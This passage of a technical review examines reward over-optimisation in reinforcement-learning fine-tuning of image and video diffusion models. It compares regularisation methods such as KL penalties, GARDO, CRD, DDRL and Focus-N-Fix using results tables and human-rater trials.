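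The adversarial account doesn't explain every fault. He et al. mention both visual noise and extreme saturation as ways to exploit a reward model. The account explains noise well, because a fine pattern can raise the score without depicting anything. It is less suited to saturation. If a score rises steadily as colours become more vivid, the lowest score near each picture rises at the same rate, so optimising that lowest score still rewards saturation. Policy-gradient training also produced over-saturated pictures and unrequested people, even though it never uses the reward's gradient. These faults look more like the result of false cues that the reward model has learned, and correcting them would require better preference data or an additional reward.

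### Damage that scores and sample pictures miss

Loss of variety, which a score for a single image can't detect, was among the first faults researchers reported. In 2023, Clark and colleagues saw DRaFT collapse into near-copies of one image. The problem still occurs. When Liu and colleagues trained with Flow-GRPO on human preferences without a KL penalty, image quality held up but visual diversity collapsed. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) also lists collapsed variety as a result of reward hacking, along with repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns. It attributes all three to using the same reward at every denoising step, although early and late steps do different work.

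Scores from models not used in training can rise while pictures get visibly worse, too. After training on HPSv2, the generator of Wang, Li and colleagues scored higher than the original on PickScore, ImageReward and aesthetics, even though its pictures tended to be over-saturated. All three scores come from human ratings or choices, as HPSv2 does, so they may share its bias towards vivid colour. Results did fall on a different kind of test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether the pictures met specific requirements in the prompts. The overall result fell from 61.3% to 58.8%, and the result for prompts that asked for a particular style fell from 83.9% to 75.2%. In a separate check, Gemini agreed with the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time.

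Even that test did not detect the drift towards darkness. The generator trained on UnifiedReward met 63.6% of the prompts' requirements, more than the original did, and improved on all the quality scores. The evidence that its pictures got worse is their unnatural darkness in the published examples. Some people may like them that way, and nobody asked a panel of raters whether they did.

Published examples are also biased, because most of these papers propose a remedy, which gives the researchers a reason to choose pictures where the fault is obvious and the remedy works. A picture of an unrequested person shows that the fault can happen, but not that it happens often. Raters could easily measure its frequency by counting how many of 500 pictures contain an unrequested person before and after training, without having to judge quality.

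Damage to backgrounds is harder to measure. Hong and colleagues, Kim and Sim, and both teams led by Wang score each picture as a whole, and descriptions such as "simpler scenes" come from looking at examples. A generated picture also has no correct background to compare it with. In image editing, researchers can compare the result with the original picture and measure changes outside the target region pixel by pixel.

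## Tests of regularisation over the whole image

The most common way to limit damage from over-optimisation in text-to-image training is a KL penalty on the whole image. Several teams have trained the same generator with and without this penalty, and they disagree about how much it helps.

### The KL penalty in Flow-GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks, with and without a KL penalty. They then used other reward models to score the pictures it generated from DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts.

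| Training task | KL penalty | Task score | Aesthetics | DeQA (image quality) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects (GenEval) | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects (GenEval) | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| Preferences (PickScore) | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
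| Preferences (PickScore) | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Training on objects lowered DeQA from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty but only to 4.01 with it, and the generator did just as well on the task with the penalty. The text runs show a smaller difference in the same direction. Aesthetics fell slightly on both tasks even with the penalty, and Liu and colleagues say that some prompts still led to reward hacking.

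With PickScore as the reward, the penalty hardly changed the other scores, probably because they reward much the same things as PickScore does. It instead helped by preventing the collapse in variety, in which different starting noise gave nearly the same picture.

Liu and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty, β, to 0.04 for the object and text tasks and to 0.01 for PickScore, so that the KL divergence stayed small and nearly constant. The penalised runs needed longer training to reach the same task score, but they produced better images. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping.

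This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty on a language model worked like early stopping. But they compared models at the same KL divergence, while Liu and colleagues compared them at the same task score. Gao's penalised models had higher proxy scores at a given KL divergence, so they reached a given proxy score at a lower divergence. Past the peak in true quality, a model with lower divergence is better, so the penalty could help in Flow-GRPO even if quality depends only on divergence. Testing this would require plotting picture quality against KL divergence for runs with and without the penalty. None of the image trials discussed here compares runs at equal KL divergence.

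### Whether the penalty prevents damage or delays it

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports a less favourable result. It describes training with PPO and a critic, a copy of the generator adapted to predict the final reward from a half-finished latent. After training on GenEval alone, the generator often drew the right objects but simplified or omitted the background, and this could start very early. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but at comparable rewards, runs with and without the penalty produced similarly damaged images. The paper concludes that the penalty mainly delays the damage.

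That conclusion rests on looking at pictures, and the paper gives neither the penalty's strength nor any scores for the comparison. Other trials do give scores:

| Trial | What was about equal | Task score without and with the penalty | ImageReward, original | ImageReward, no penalty | ImageReward, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, objects | Task score | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
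| Liu and colleagues, text | Task score | 0.93, 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Ye and colleagues, text | Task score | 0.85, 0.85 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| He and colleagues, objects | Training steps | 0.94, 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| He and colleagues, text | Training steps | 0.92, 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

At equal task scores, the penalised generator had a clearly higher ImageReward in every comparison. If the penalty only slowed training, the difference should have been small. The comparisons at equal training steps are less informative, because the penalised generator had learned less of the task and may have been less damaged for that reason.

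Ye and colleagues also asked people to compare the unpenalised and penalised generators with a third, trained by the method the paper proposes. The unpenalised generator lost the vote by 53 percentage points and the penalised one by 22. The unpenalised training also started every picture in a group from the same noise, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

One comparison by He and colleagues suggests that a penalty can both delay damage and reduce it. They trained the same generator on GenEval with DiffusionNFT, a faster method that adds noise to finished pictures and trains on the result. With a penalty, the GenEval score rose from 0.72 after 400 steps to 0.90 after 1,200. Over the same period, ImageReward fell from 1.14 to 0.89 and HPSv3 from 11.5 to 10.0, so damage still built up. Without a penalty, the generator reached 0.94 on GenEval after 400 steps, but its ImageReward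 was only 0.62 and its HPSv3 score 5.7. Both are far below the final scores of the run with a penalty, although the GenEval scores differ by only 0.04.

The scores may also fail to reflect the damage that *Explicit Critic Guidance* describes. If a prompt asks only for a bench and a bear, a picture of both against a blank wall matches the prompt, and ImageReward may not score it much lower. None of these trials scored backgrounds separately, so a penalty could improve the overall scores and still leave the background too plain.

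Classifier-free guidance may explain another part of the disagreement. The runs in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* did not use it, and without guidance the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored only 0.20 on GenEval, compared with 0.63 in the tests by Liu and colleagues. If the penalty used this unguided model as its reference, it pulled the generator towards poor images with little good scenery to preserve.

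### What a strong penalty costs

Staying close to a reference model is unhelpful when that model is bad at the task. He et al. tested this by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects, then asking for ten or eleven. Each run lasted 2,000 steps.

| Run | Accuracy on the training task | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28% | 1% | 1% |
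| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO, their own method | 77% | 38% | 18% |

With β at 0.04, the generator gained only 13 percentage points on the training task, compared with 49 without a penalty. The weaker penalty also reduced this gain, but made almost no difference for ten or eleven objects.

Because the runs had equal training time, the table can't show whether the strong penalty blocks improvement or only slows it. The Flow-GRPO results suggest that the penalty mostly slows improvement. Liu and colleagues used the same β of 0.04 and still raised GenEval's counting score from 0.50 to 0.95. After training on two to four objects, their generator's accuracy on five or six objects rose from 13% to 48%. A penalised generator can therefore learn to do things its reference model does badly, if the developer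 trains it for longer.

### Penalising only suspicious pictures

GARDO, a method by He and colleagues, is designed to avoid this drawback. It applies the KL penalty only to images whose reward seems implausibly high, and it regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the generator.

To find suspicious pictures, GARDO compares the training reward with two other scores, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetics predictor. It works out each picture's win rate within the batch on every score, and then calculates

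U = (win rate on the training reward) − (average win rate on the other two scores)

Suppose a picture of a shop sign beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward. Its U is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so it is a likely exploit. A picture that scores well on all three has a U near zero.

GARDO starts by penalising the 10% of pictures with the highest U. It raises this share by a tenth if the average U exceeds every value from the previous 20 rounds, and lowers it by a tenth if the average falls below all of them. In practice, the share stayed at about 10%. GARDO replaces the reference model when the KL term passes 0.0001 or after 100 updates, whichever comes first.

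GARDO's third component encourages variety by multiplying each picture's advantage by its distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, as measured by a separate vision network. It does this only when the advantage is positive, to avoid rewarding bad pictures for being unusual.

The main GenEval comparison ran for 2,000 steps:

| Run | GenEval | Aesthetics | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
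| Original model | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the variety component | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned the task as fast as training without a penalty and did much less damage. However, aesthetics and ImageReward are not independent tests here, because GARDO uses both to select which pictures to penalise. HPSv3 is a fairer test, and GARDO's pictures scored slightly lower on it than the original model's. Part of the improvement came from the variety component, which raised HPSv3 from 8.61 to 9.27.

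The ordinary KL penalty gave the best HPSv3 score, but He and colleagues trained that run only to a GenEval score of 0.81, not to 0.95. Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 with an ordinary penalty, and their ImageReward score rose 0.16 above the original model's, compared with 0.12 for GARDO. The two papers' tests aren't identical, but these figures suggest that GARDO trains faster than an ordinary penalty but doesn't produce better pictures.

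GARDO also depends on the other scores detecting faults that the training reward misses. The LAION predictor did worse than chance in Hong and colleagues' test, so it will often fail to flag a misshapen object. GARDO would not penalise a fault that raises all three scores.

### Moving the reference model

Each replacement of the reference model weakens the penalty, because k rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/k. GARDO replaces the reference model at least every 100 updates, so a 2,000-step run has about 20 or more replacements. Over 20 rounds, a β of 0.04 would be as weak as a β of 0.002 in a single round.

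Real training stops well short of the optimum in each round, so the formula overstates the problem. Still, in GARDO's text run, two other scores fell slightly as text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96 between 600 and 1,400 steps. HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, and the GenEval score, which this run didn't train on, fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Longer training might add to these losses.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (CRD) describes a method that also uses a moving reference but adds a separate penalty for drifting from the original model. Its reward term uses the same rearranged formula as DPO, in which the reward equals β · log( p(x) / p₀(x) ) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In this term, p₀ is the moving reference, a slowly updated average of recent versions of the generator. CRD subtracts a weighted group average from both sides, which removes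 the constant, and trains the generator until the two sides match.

Updating the reference quickly to follow the generator made text accuracy rise faster, but the pictures collapsed to plain lettering on flat backgrounds. The KL divergence from the original model also became large and unstable.

### Making the penalty depend on the reward

The penalty that ties CRD to the original model varies from picture to picture. Its strength is

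β(x) = r(x) · β₀

where r is the raw reward on a scale from 0 to 1. In the text runs β₀ was 0.1, so a sign with an accuracy of 0.2 got a penalty of strength 0.02, and a perfect sign got the full 0.1. The generator can change a lot where it is doing badly, but not where it already scores well and has little to gain except by exploiting the reward.

GARDO therefore does not penalise a good picture with a high reward if the other reward models also score it highly. CRD penalises such a picture as strongly as an exploit with the same reward, but it requires no other reward models.

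CRD also measures drift from the guided version of the original model. If there were no reward, this penalty would train the generator to match that version's images without using guidance itself.

| Method | GenEval | Aesthetics | ImageReward | Text accuracy | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| CRD | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 |
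| DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 5.30 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 |

At similar task scores, CRD's pictures were about as good as those from Flow-GRPO with an ordinary penalty, but CRD converges much faster. The main runs needed at most four H100 processors and less than 36 hours. DiffusionNFT did much worse on ImageReward, particularly after text training, but it had reached a higher text accuracy, so that comparison isn't at equal reward.

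There is less evidence for varying the penalty with the reward. The paper compares a constant and a varying penalty using training curves and sample pictures, and reports that the varying penalty speeds up learning with very little loss of quality. The scores in the table reflect every part of the method, including the guided reference and the slow updates, so they don't show how much the varying penalty contributed.

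### Anchoring to data

Ye and colleagues attribute the ordinary penalty's failures to the fact that it measures drift on the generator's own samples. Their video experiment with noise textures used a β of 0.1, ten times their usual value, so the penalty is unlikely to have failed there merely because it was too weak.

Their alternative, data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), measures drift on a fixed set of real or synthetic pictures. The penalty is KL(q ‖ p), where q is the distribution of those pictures and p is the generator's. This reverses the usual order, so the average is over the data. Minimising this penalty is equivalent to minimising the loss used in ordinary diffusion training. DDRL can therefore add noise to the fixed pictures and penalise the generator for predicting that noise badly. A generator that has stopped drawing detailed scenery should do badly on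 pictures that contain it.

Reversing the KL divergence on its own would change the best distribution. Ye and colleagues correct for this by transforming the reward, and maximise

E[ −e^(−(r − Z)/β) ] − KL(q ‖ p)

where Z is a constant for each prompt. At the maximum, a small change in the probability of any picture must leave the total unchanged, which gives

−e^(−(r − Z)/β) + q(x)/p(x) = 0

and therefore p(x) = q(x) · e^((r − Z)/β). This is the same best distribution as under the ordinary penalty, with the data in place of the reference model. However, the algorithm they actually ran leaves out the exponential transformation and uses GRPO's advantages, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it.

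They tested DDRL mainly on Cosmos 2.5, a video generator from NVIDIA, in versions with 2 and 14 billion parameters. Fifteen people cast about 9,600 votes on pairs of videos without knowing which method had made which. For the smaller model, making videos from text with a reward called VideoAlign, the results after 128 rounds were:

| Training | Reward | Share of votes minus DDRL's share |
|---|---|---|
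| None | 0.408 | −22.9 points |
| No penalty (DanceGRPO) | 0.715 | −10.5 points |
| KL penalty (Flow-GRPO) | 0.408 | −6.7 points |
| DDRL | 0.604 | – |

DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO that uses shared starting noise instead of a KL penalty, achieved the highest reward, but partly by lowering how well the videos matched the prompt. The score for prompt match, one of three that make up VideoAlign, fell from 1.69 to 1.50. Flow-GRPO's KL penalty prevented any gain in reward. DDRL raised all three scores.

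DDRL won all 24 such comparisons, which covered both model sizes, two rewards and videos made from text or from a starting image. Some of its leads were only 3 to 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance with about 400 votes per comparison, but chance is unlikely to favour DDRL every time. Half of the voters were authors of the paper. The voting was blind, but they may have recognised the look of their own method's videos.

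Ye and colleagues trained each method for the same time, stopping at 128 rounds because, after 256, voters preferred the original model's videos to those from either rival method. Voters still preferred DDRL's videos to the original's after 256 rounds. Stopping early therefore helped the rival methods.

Ye and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text in still images, and chose checkpoints with similar accuracy. They had no real data, so they anchored the generator to images from the original model, which often had wrong lettering but detailed backgrounds. DDRL reached a text accuracy of 0.82, slightly below the 0.85 of the other methods, and its ImageReward of 1.14 was close to the original model's 1.13. The other methods tended to simplify the scene around a large, centred caption. DDRL's 22-point lead over the KL-penalised generator comes from this test.

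DDRL's slightly lower accuracy may have helped it in the vote, though probably not by 22 points. The result also supports the argument that the ordinary penalty measures drift on the wrong pictures, because both methods drew on the same original model for their anchor. The learning rates also differed, though, so it isn't a clean test.

Ye and colleagues also suggest a warning sign that doesn't require human judges. When a generator's error at predicting noise in the data rose by more than 10%, its output had usually deteriorated. A developer could check this error during any kind of training.

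### Adding rewards and limiting updates

Developers can also add a reward that covers what the main one leaves out, instead of measuring drift. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* added the preference score HPS to GenEval, and the generator kept the requested objects and drew fuller scenes around them. This only delayed the simplified pictures, which returned after long enough training, so the paper still recommends early stopping.

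The extra rewards also slowed progress on the original task. With GenEval, HPS and CLIP weighted equally, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.92 on GenEval after 300 rounds, compared with 0.98 when trained on GenEval alone. The slowdown was larger when He and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetics and 10% ImageReward. Text accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO, which uses the aesthetics and ImageReward scores only to choose which pictures to penalise.

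Ba and colleagues argue that using a weighted sum of rewards contributes to over-optimisation, because the highest achievable scores differ between prompts. The usual loss is a constant minus the weighted rewards, which treats the constant as a target for every prompt. The constant's value is harmless in itself because it doesn't affect the gradient. But the loss doesn't stop training from pushing for a higher score once a prompt's images are as good as they can get, and exploiting the reward may then be the only way to raise the score.

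Pareto-guided optimal transport sets a separate target for each prompt. Before training, the generator draws many pictures for the prompt, and the method keeps those that no other picture matches or beats on every score. These form the Pareto frontier. During training, optimal transport pairs the scores of worse pictures with nearby points on the frontier, and the loss is the remaining distance between them. The targets are scores the generator has already achieved, which limits how far training can raise a picture's scores.

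That version is for rewards that are easy to exploit. Ba and colleagues judge this by how often a reward predicts human choices, which ranges from 60% for CLIP to 88% for HP, a preference score. A vision-language model checks for early signs of collapse. When it finds them, it removes the reward responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. With only the more accurate rewards left, the frontier can move outwards as the generator improves.

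Human evaluators preferred the method's pictures in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 48% of the pictures beat the baseline on two reward model scores at once. People therefore often preferred pictures for which at least one score was no higher than the baseline's.

*GRPO-Guard*, by Wang, Liang and colleagues, limits the size of each update instead. GRPO compares how likely a denoising step is under the new weights and the old ones, and further gains stop counting once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. In flow models the ratio tends to fall below 1 and varies more at some steps than at others, so the upper limit often fails to stop large updates towards high-scoring pictures. GRPO-Guard rescales the ratio at each step so that the limit works as intended. This prevents sudden jumps, but many small updates can still move the generator far from the original model.

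## A regional constraint tested with human raters

A penalty on changes to the whole image discourages both the damage and the repair the developer wants. Focus-N-Fix, the method by Xing and colleagues that raised the stop sign's score to 0.92, penalises changes only outside the faulty part of the picture. Most trials of whole-image penalties judged the results with other reward models, but Xing and colleagues also asked people to compare the pictures.

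### The objective

Each training step starts with a prompt and some starting noise. The original generator, whose weights stay frozen, turns them into a reference picture, I₀. Another network marks the faulty region of I₀, which gives a mask M with the value 1 inside that region and 0 elsewhere. The generator in training then makes a new picture, I, from the same prompt and noise. Its weights change so as to maximise

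r(I, c) − β · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (I₀ − I)‖

where r is the reward and c the prompt. The difference I₀ − I is the change in each colour value, and multiplying it by 1 − M (⊙ means value by value) sets the changes inside the faulty region to zero. The double bars stand for the norm of what is left, which is the square root of the sum of its squares.

At the start of training both generators have the same weights, so the two pictures are identical and the penalty is zero. Any later difference comes from training. The mask depends only on the reference picture, so the generator can't reduce the penalty by producing pictures with larger faulty regions. The reward still covers the whole picture, so training can change the background if the change raises the reward by more than the penalty it adds.

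Suppose picture A scores 0.90 but changes three pixels outside the mask by 0.3 each, counting one brightness value per pixel. The norm of these changes is √(3 · 0.3²) = 0.52. Picture B scores 0.85 and changes nothing there. With the penalty, A's score is 0.90 − 0.52β and B's is still 0.85, so B ranks higher whenever β exceeds 0.05/0.52, or about 0.10.

Xing and colleagues used much smaller values of β, 0.001 for artefacts and 0.0005 for safety. Real pictures need a smaller β because they have far more values to add up. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.001, B wins once A has changed more than about 28,000 of them by 0.3, which is 3.5% of the picture. DRaFT, the same fine-tuning without the penalty, changed pictures by an average equivalent to a norm of about 150. If nearly all of that change lay outside the mask, the penalty would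 be about 0.15, enough to offset most of the 0.18 that DRaFT added to the stop sign's score.

The regional constraint uses an unsquared norm, whereas the KL penalty for a denoising step uses a squared one. Under the regional constraint, a shift of 0.01 in every value outside the region is penalised a tenth as much as a shift of 0.1, compared with a hundredth as much under the KL penalty. The regional constraint therefore penalises slight drift across a whole background relatively heavily.

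It measures colour values, though, not quality, so moving a fence a few pixels to the left can incur a larger penalty than smudging a small face in the distance, although most people would mind the smudge more.

### Where the masks come from

For artefacts, Xing and colleagues took both the reward and the masks from the network that Liang and colleagues trained on human feedback. Liang's annotators had rated each picture and clicked on the places that looked implausible or didn't match the prompt. Each click marked a disc whose radius was a twentieth of the picture's height, so a few clicks could cover a misshapen hand. Averaging the three annotators' discs gives a heatmap in which a spot that all three marked has the value 1 and a spot that only one marked has the value 1/3.

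The network learned to predict these heatmaps for new pictures. It processes the picture and the prompt together, so its output for each part of the picture can depend on the prompt. Further layers turn the result into a map with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and training minimises the squared difference from the annotators' map. The same layers produce maps of artefacts and maps of mismatches with the prompt, depending on a short label placed before the prompt, such as "implausibility heatmap". With this label, the predicted artefact maps had a correlation of 0.56 with the human ones, compared with 0.43 for a version with separate output layers for each kind of map.

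Maps of mismatches were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.21. Liang and colleagues suggest that the annotations for these maps are noisier. If a prompt asks for a dog and the picture has none, annotators have no obvious place to click.

Later predictors are better, at least at scoring. In *ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model draws boxes around suspected flaws and reasons about them before giving scores and heatmaps. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with human ratings, compared with 0.59 for the previous best. But Guo and colleagues trained it on the same discs, which often include sound areas or miss part of a fault, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiffDoctor*.

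Xing and colleagues had no annotated regions for sexual or violent content, so they made masks from ordinary classifiers that give each picture a single score. Differentiating the score with respect to each pixel shows where a small change would affect it most. They smoothed the resulting speckled map before using it. Such maps are easy to make from any differentiable score, but they show what the score is sensitive to, which may not be where the fault is. When Liang and colleagues used a gradient map from CLIP to find mismatches with the prompt, its correlation with the human maps was only 0.015. Detecting nudity is a different task, so the maps in Focus-N-Fix may well be better.

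Both kinds of heatmap then go through the same steps, which remove pixels below a threshold, keep the main connected patches, and expand those patches slightly to give the generator some room for the repair.

### Why the finished generator needs no mask

Liang and colleagues had already used their heatmaps to repair individual pictures. They turned each heatmap into a mask, used the generator Muse to redraw the masked area several times, and kept the version with the highest predicted plausibility. This method needs a new heatmap for every picture and doesn't improve the generator.

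Focus-N-Fix uses the mask only to calculate the penalty during training. The generator's weights store what it learns, so it can then be used as usual, with no heatmap or extra computation. Training does need extra computation, to make a reference picture and a mask at every step. Fine-tuning took 8 to 10 hours on four of Google's TPU processors.

The drawback is that nothing enforces the constraint on a new picture. The generator has only learned from many training prompts to repair certain faults and leave other things alone, and this behaviour has to generalise to new prompts.

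The constraint largely kept the new pictures close to the old ones. On the artefact test prompts, the average PSNR between the old and new pictures was 21.6 with the constraint and 15.4 without it. The typical difference at each pixel was therefore about a twelfth of the brightness range instead of a sixth. On 419 safety test prompts, the average PSNR was 22.3 with the constraint and 13.1 without it.

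Xing and colleagues describe the changes outside the faulty region as typically imperceptible, but these numbers can't confirm that because they cover the whole picture, including the repair. All of the difference that remained with the constraint could come from a repair that changed 8% of a picture by 0.3, or from a faint change everywhere. Measuring PSNR separately inside and outside the mask would have distinguished between these explanations.

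### The human trial

Xing and colleagues ran one experiment with the artefact reward and another with a safety reward, the negative of a classifier's score for sexually explicit content. Each experiment used 100 test prompts. The artefact prompts came from two public collections, and the safety prompts came from an internal set of neutral requests, such as "A statue of a mermaid", that tended to produce nudity.

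Eleven raters recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific compared each method's picture with the original generator's picture for the same prompt. For each quality, they judged the new picture better, comparable or worse. A picture counted as improved or worsened if one side led by three votes.

The trial compared Focus-N-Fix with several methods besides DRaFT. Reward guidance uses the reward's gradient to push each denoising step towards a higher score, without changing the model's weights. The masked version does this only within the faulty region. Safe Latent Diffusion, which was used only in the safety experiment, steers generation away from unsafe content.

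| Artefact experiment | Artefacts improved | Artefacts worsened | Match with the prompt worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward guidance | 28% | 21% | 22% |
| Reward guidance with a mask | 24% | 21% | 15% |
| DRaFT | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| Focus-N-Fix | 56% | 7% | 7% |

| Safety experiment | Safety improved | Safety worsened | Artefacts or match with the prompt worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 63% | 8% | 41% |
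| Reward guidance | 48% | 3% | 42% |
| Reward guidance with a mask | 51% | 6% | 27% |
| DRaFT | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |

The constraint's main benefit was less damage. With 100 pictures per method, the difference between 56% and 54% is too small to be meaningful, and even the one between 69% and 59% could be due to chance. The differences in damage, 7% against 23% and 26% against 52%, are too large to be due to chance.

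The published examples show the damage. For the prompt "A power drill", the original generator had merged the drill with another object. DRaFT changed the drill's shape and added hands. When the prompt asked for a fox in a one-piece swimsuit, DRaFT drew a bikini instead.

A margin of three votes out of eleven can easily arise by chance. If each rater had picked one of the three answers at random, 18% of the pictures would have counted as worse and another 18% as better. Reward guidance did little better than chance in the artefact experiment.

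Another reason to expect fewer bad verdicts for Focus-N-Fix is that it changes pictures less, and raters often call similar pictures comparable. But smaller changes alone should also have reduced the share of improved pictures. That share didn't fall, so the constraint mostly removed changes that people disliked or didn't care about.

Average votes followed a similar pattern. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference over the original, Focus-N-Fix scored 0.29 for artefacts and DRaFT 0.21. Focus-N-Fix also raised the match with the prompt by 0.10, although the artefact reward doesn't measure it. Xing and colleagues explain that many of these prompts asked for text in the picture, so repairing garbled letters also improved the match.

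In the safety experiment, the averages for artefacts and match with the prompt were close to zero for Focus-N-Fix, at 0.04 and 0.00, so pictures that got better roughly offset the 26% that got worse in one respect or the other. With DRaFT, both averages were negative, at −0.10 and −0.15.

### What masking did for reward guidance

The trial's only comparison that isolates the effect of the mask is between the two versions of reward guidance. In the safety experiment, the mask cut the share of pictures that got worse in other ways from 42% to 27%, which is probably not due to chance, and safety improved about as often as without it. In the artefact experiment, the share of pictures that matched the prompt less well fell from 22% to 15% with the mask, but neither version reduced artefacts much.

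Confining the reward's influence to the faulty region seems to help. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the constraint, because applying the reward to only part of the image also weakens its overall influence. A weaker reward applied to the whole image might have avoided some of the same damage.

Masked guidance limits where the reward can act directly but, unlike Focus-N-Fix, doesn't compare the result with a reference picture. The later denoising steps take the whole half-finished image as input, so a change inside the mask can still spread to the rest.

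### What the constraint costs

In the stop sign example, the constraint both raised the score and protected the scenery. Average results from other tests show that it doesn't always do both. Xing and colleagues repeated the safety training on SDXL, a larger and later version of Stable Diffusion, and tested it on the 100 prompts with the most noticeable problems. They also compared Focus-N-Fix on the older generator with UCE, which edits the weights to erase a concept, in this case nudity. They used an automatic measure called VNLI to assess how well the pictures matched their prompts.

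| Generator and method | Change in safety reward | PSNR against the original picture | Change in VNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, DRaFT | +0.33 | 12.4 | −0.031 |
| SDXL, Focus-N-Fix | +0.21 | 20.9 | +0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, UCE | +0.30 | 13.5 | −0.155 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, Focus-N-Fix | +0.14 | 22.3 | −0.008 |

On SDXL, the gain in reward was more than a third smaller with the constraint. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since making a picture less sexual can require a different pose or added clothing that doesn't fit within the mask. The training settings may also be responsible. Xing and colleagues used the same β for SDXL as before, although its 1024 × 1024 pictures have four times as many colour values as the earlier ones. The same average change therefore gives twice the norm, so the penalty was in effect twice as strong.

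The lower reward also makes the damage comparison harder to interpret. A comparison at equal reward would be fairer, and a developer could make one with an earlier checkpoint from the DRaFT run.

People didn't rate any of the SDXL pictures, so it isn't known whether DRaFT's higher reward there meant safer pictures. In the human trial on the older generator, Focus-N-Fix's pictures got a higher average safety rating than DRaFT's, 0.48 against 0.36.

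### The forgetting test

Fine-tuning for safety can also harm pictures that had no safety problem. To measure this, Xing and colleagues used the generators from the safety experiment to make four pictures for each of the 1,632 prompts in PartiPrompts, a public collection designed to test many skills. They used VNLI to compare how well the pictures matched their prompts before and after fine-tuning.

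Scores fell significantly more with DRaFT than with Focus-N-Fix in three of the collection's categories, which cover basic prompts, perspective, and the properties and positions of objects. One prompt in the last category, "A red box next to a blue box", has nothing to do with sexual content. On SDXL, the average score over all prompts fell by 0.026 with DRaFT and by 0.002 with Focus-N-Fix.

This is useful evidence because it covers far more prompts than the human trial, and Xing and colleagues didn't choose them for their faults. It also shows that the constraint protects the generator's skills as well as individual backgrounds, probably because the penalty makes the generator reproduce most of each training picture exactly, which it can do only if it keeps most of its existing abilities. But VNLI measures only whether a picture matches its prompt, so a background that became plainer or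 blurrier without contradicting the prompt would probably not lower the score.

### How far the results carry over

Xing and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion v1.4, which dates from 2022, partly because it readily produces unsafe pictures. People found only about 10% of the pictures that Liang and colleagues studied free of artefacts, and many of those studied came from generators of the same family. With a generator that makes fewer mistakes, the mask would often be empty, and the objective would then mostly keep the picture unchanged. The SDXL tests suggest that the method also works on a somewhat newer generator, but they relied on automatic scores and sample pictures.

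Xing and colleagues used test prompts for which the original generator had produced an obvious fault. A new picture will tend to have fewer faults than one selected for having them, even if the generator has learned nothing, so this selection could inflate the improvement figures for both Focus-N-Fix and DRaFT. DRaFT probably gained more from it, because it redraws much of the picture while Focus-N-Fix keeps most of it, so the selection doesn't explain why Focus-N-Fix did at least as well as DRaFT. A simple check would have been to include pictures from the original generator with different starting noise.

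Apart from the forgetting test, the trial also doesn't show what happens to pictures that were fine to begin with. Those pictures may matter more to a developer who wants to release the fine-tuned generator to everyone.

Xing and colleagues also chose β using test data. They tried several values on the 419 safety prompts, required the pictures to stay close to the originals on PSNR and two other similarity measures, and looked through many of the results. The 100 prompts in the human safety experiment came from those 419. Tuning one number this way is unlikely to explain a fall from 52% to 26%, but it gave Focus-N-Fix an advantage that DRaFT didn't have.

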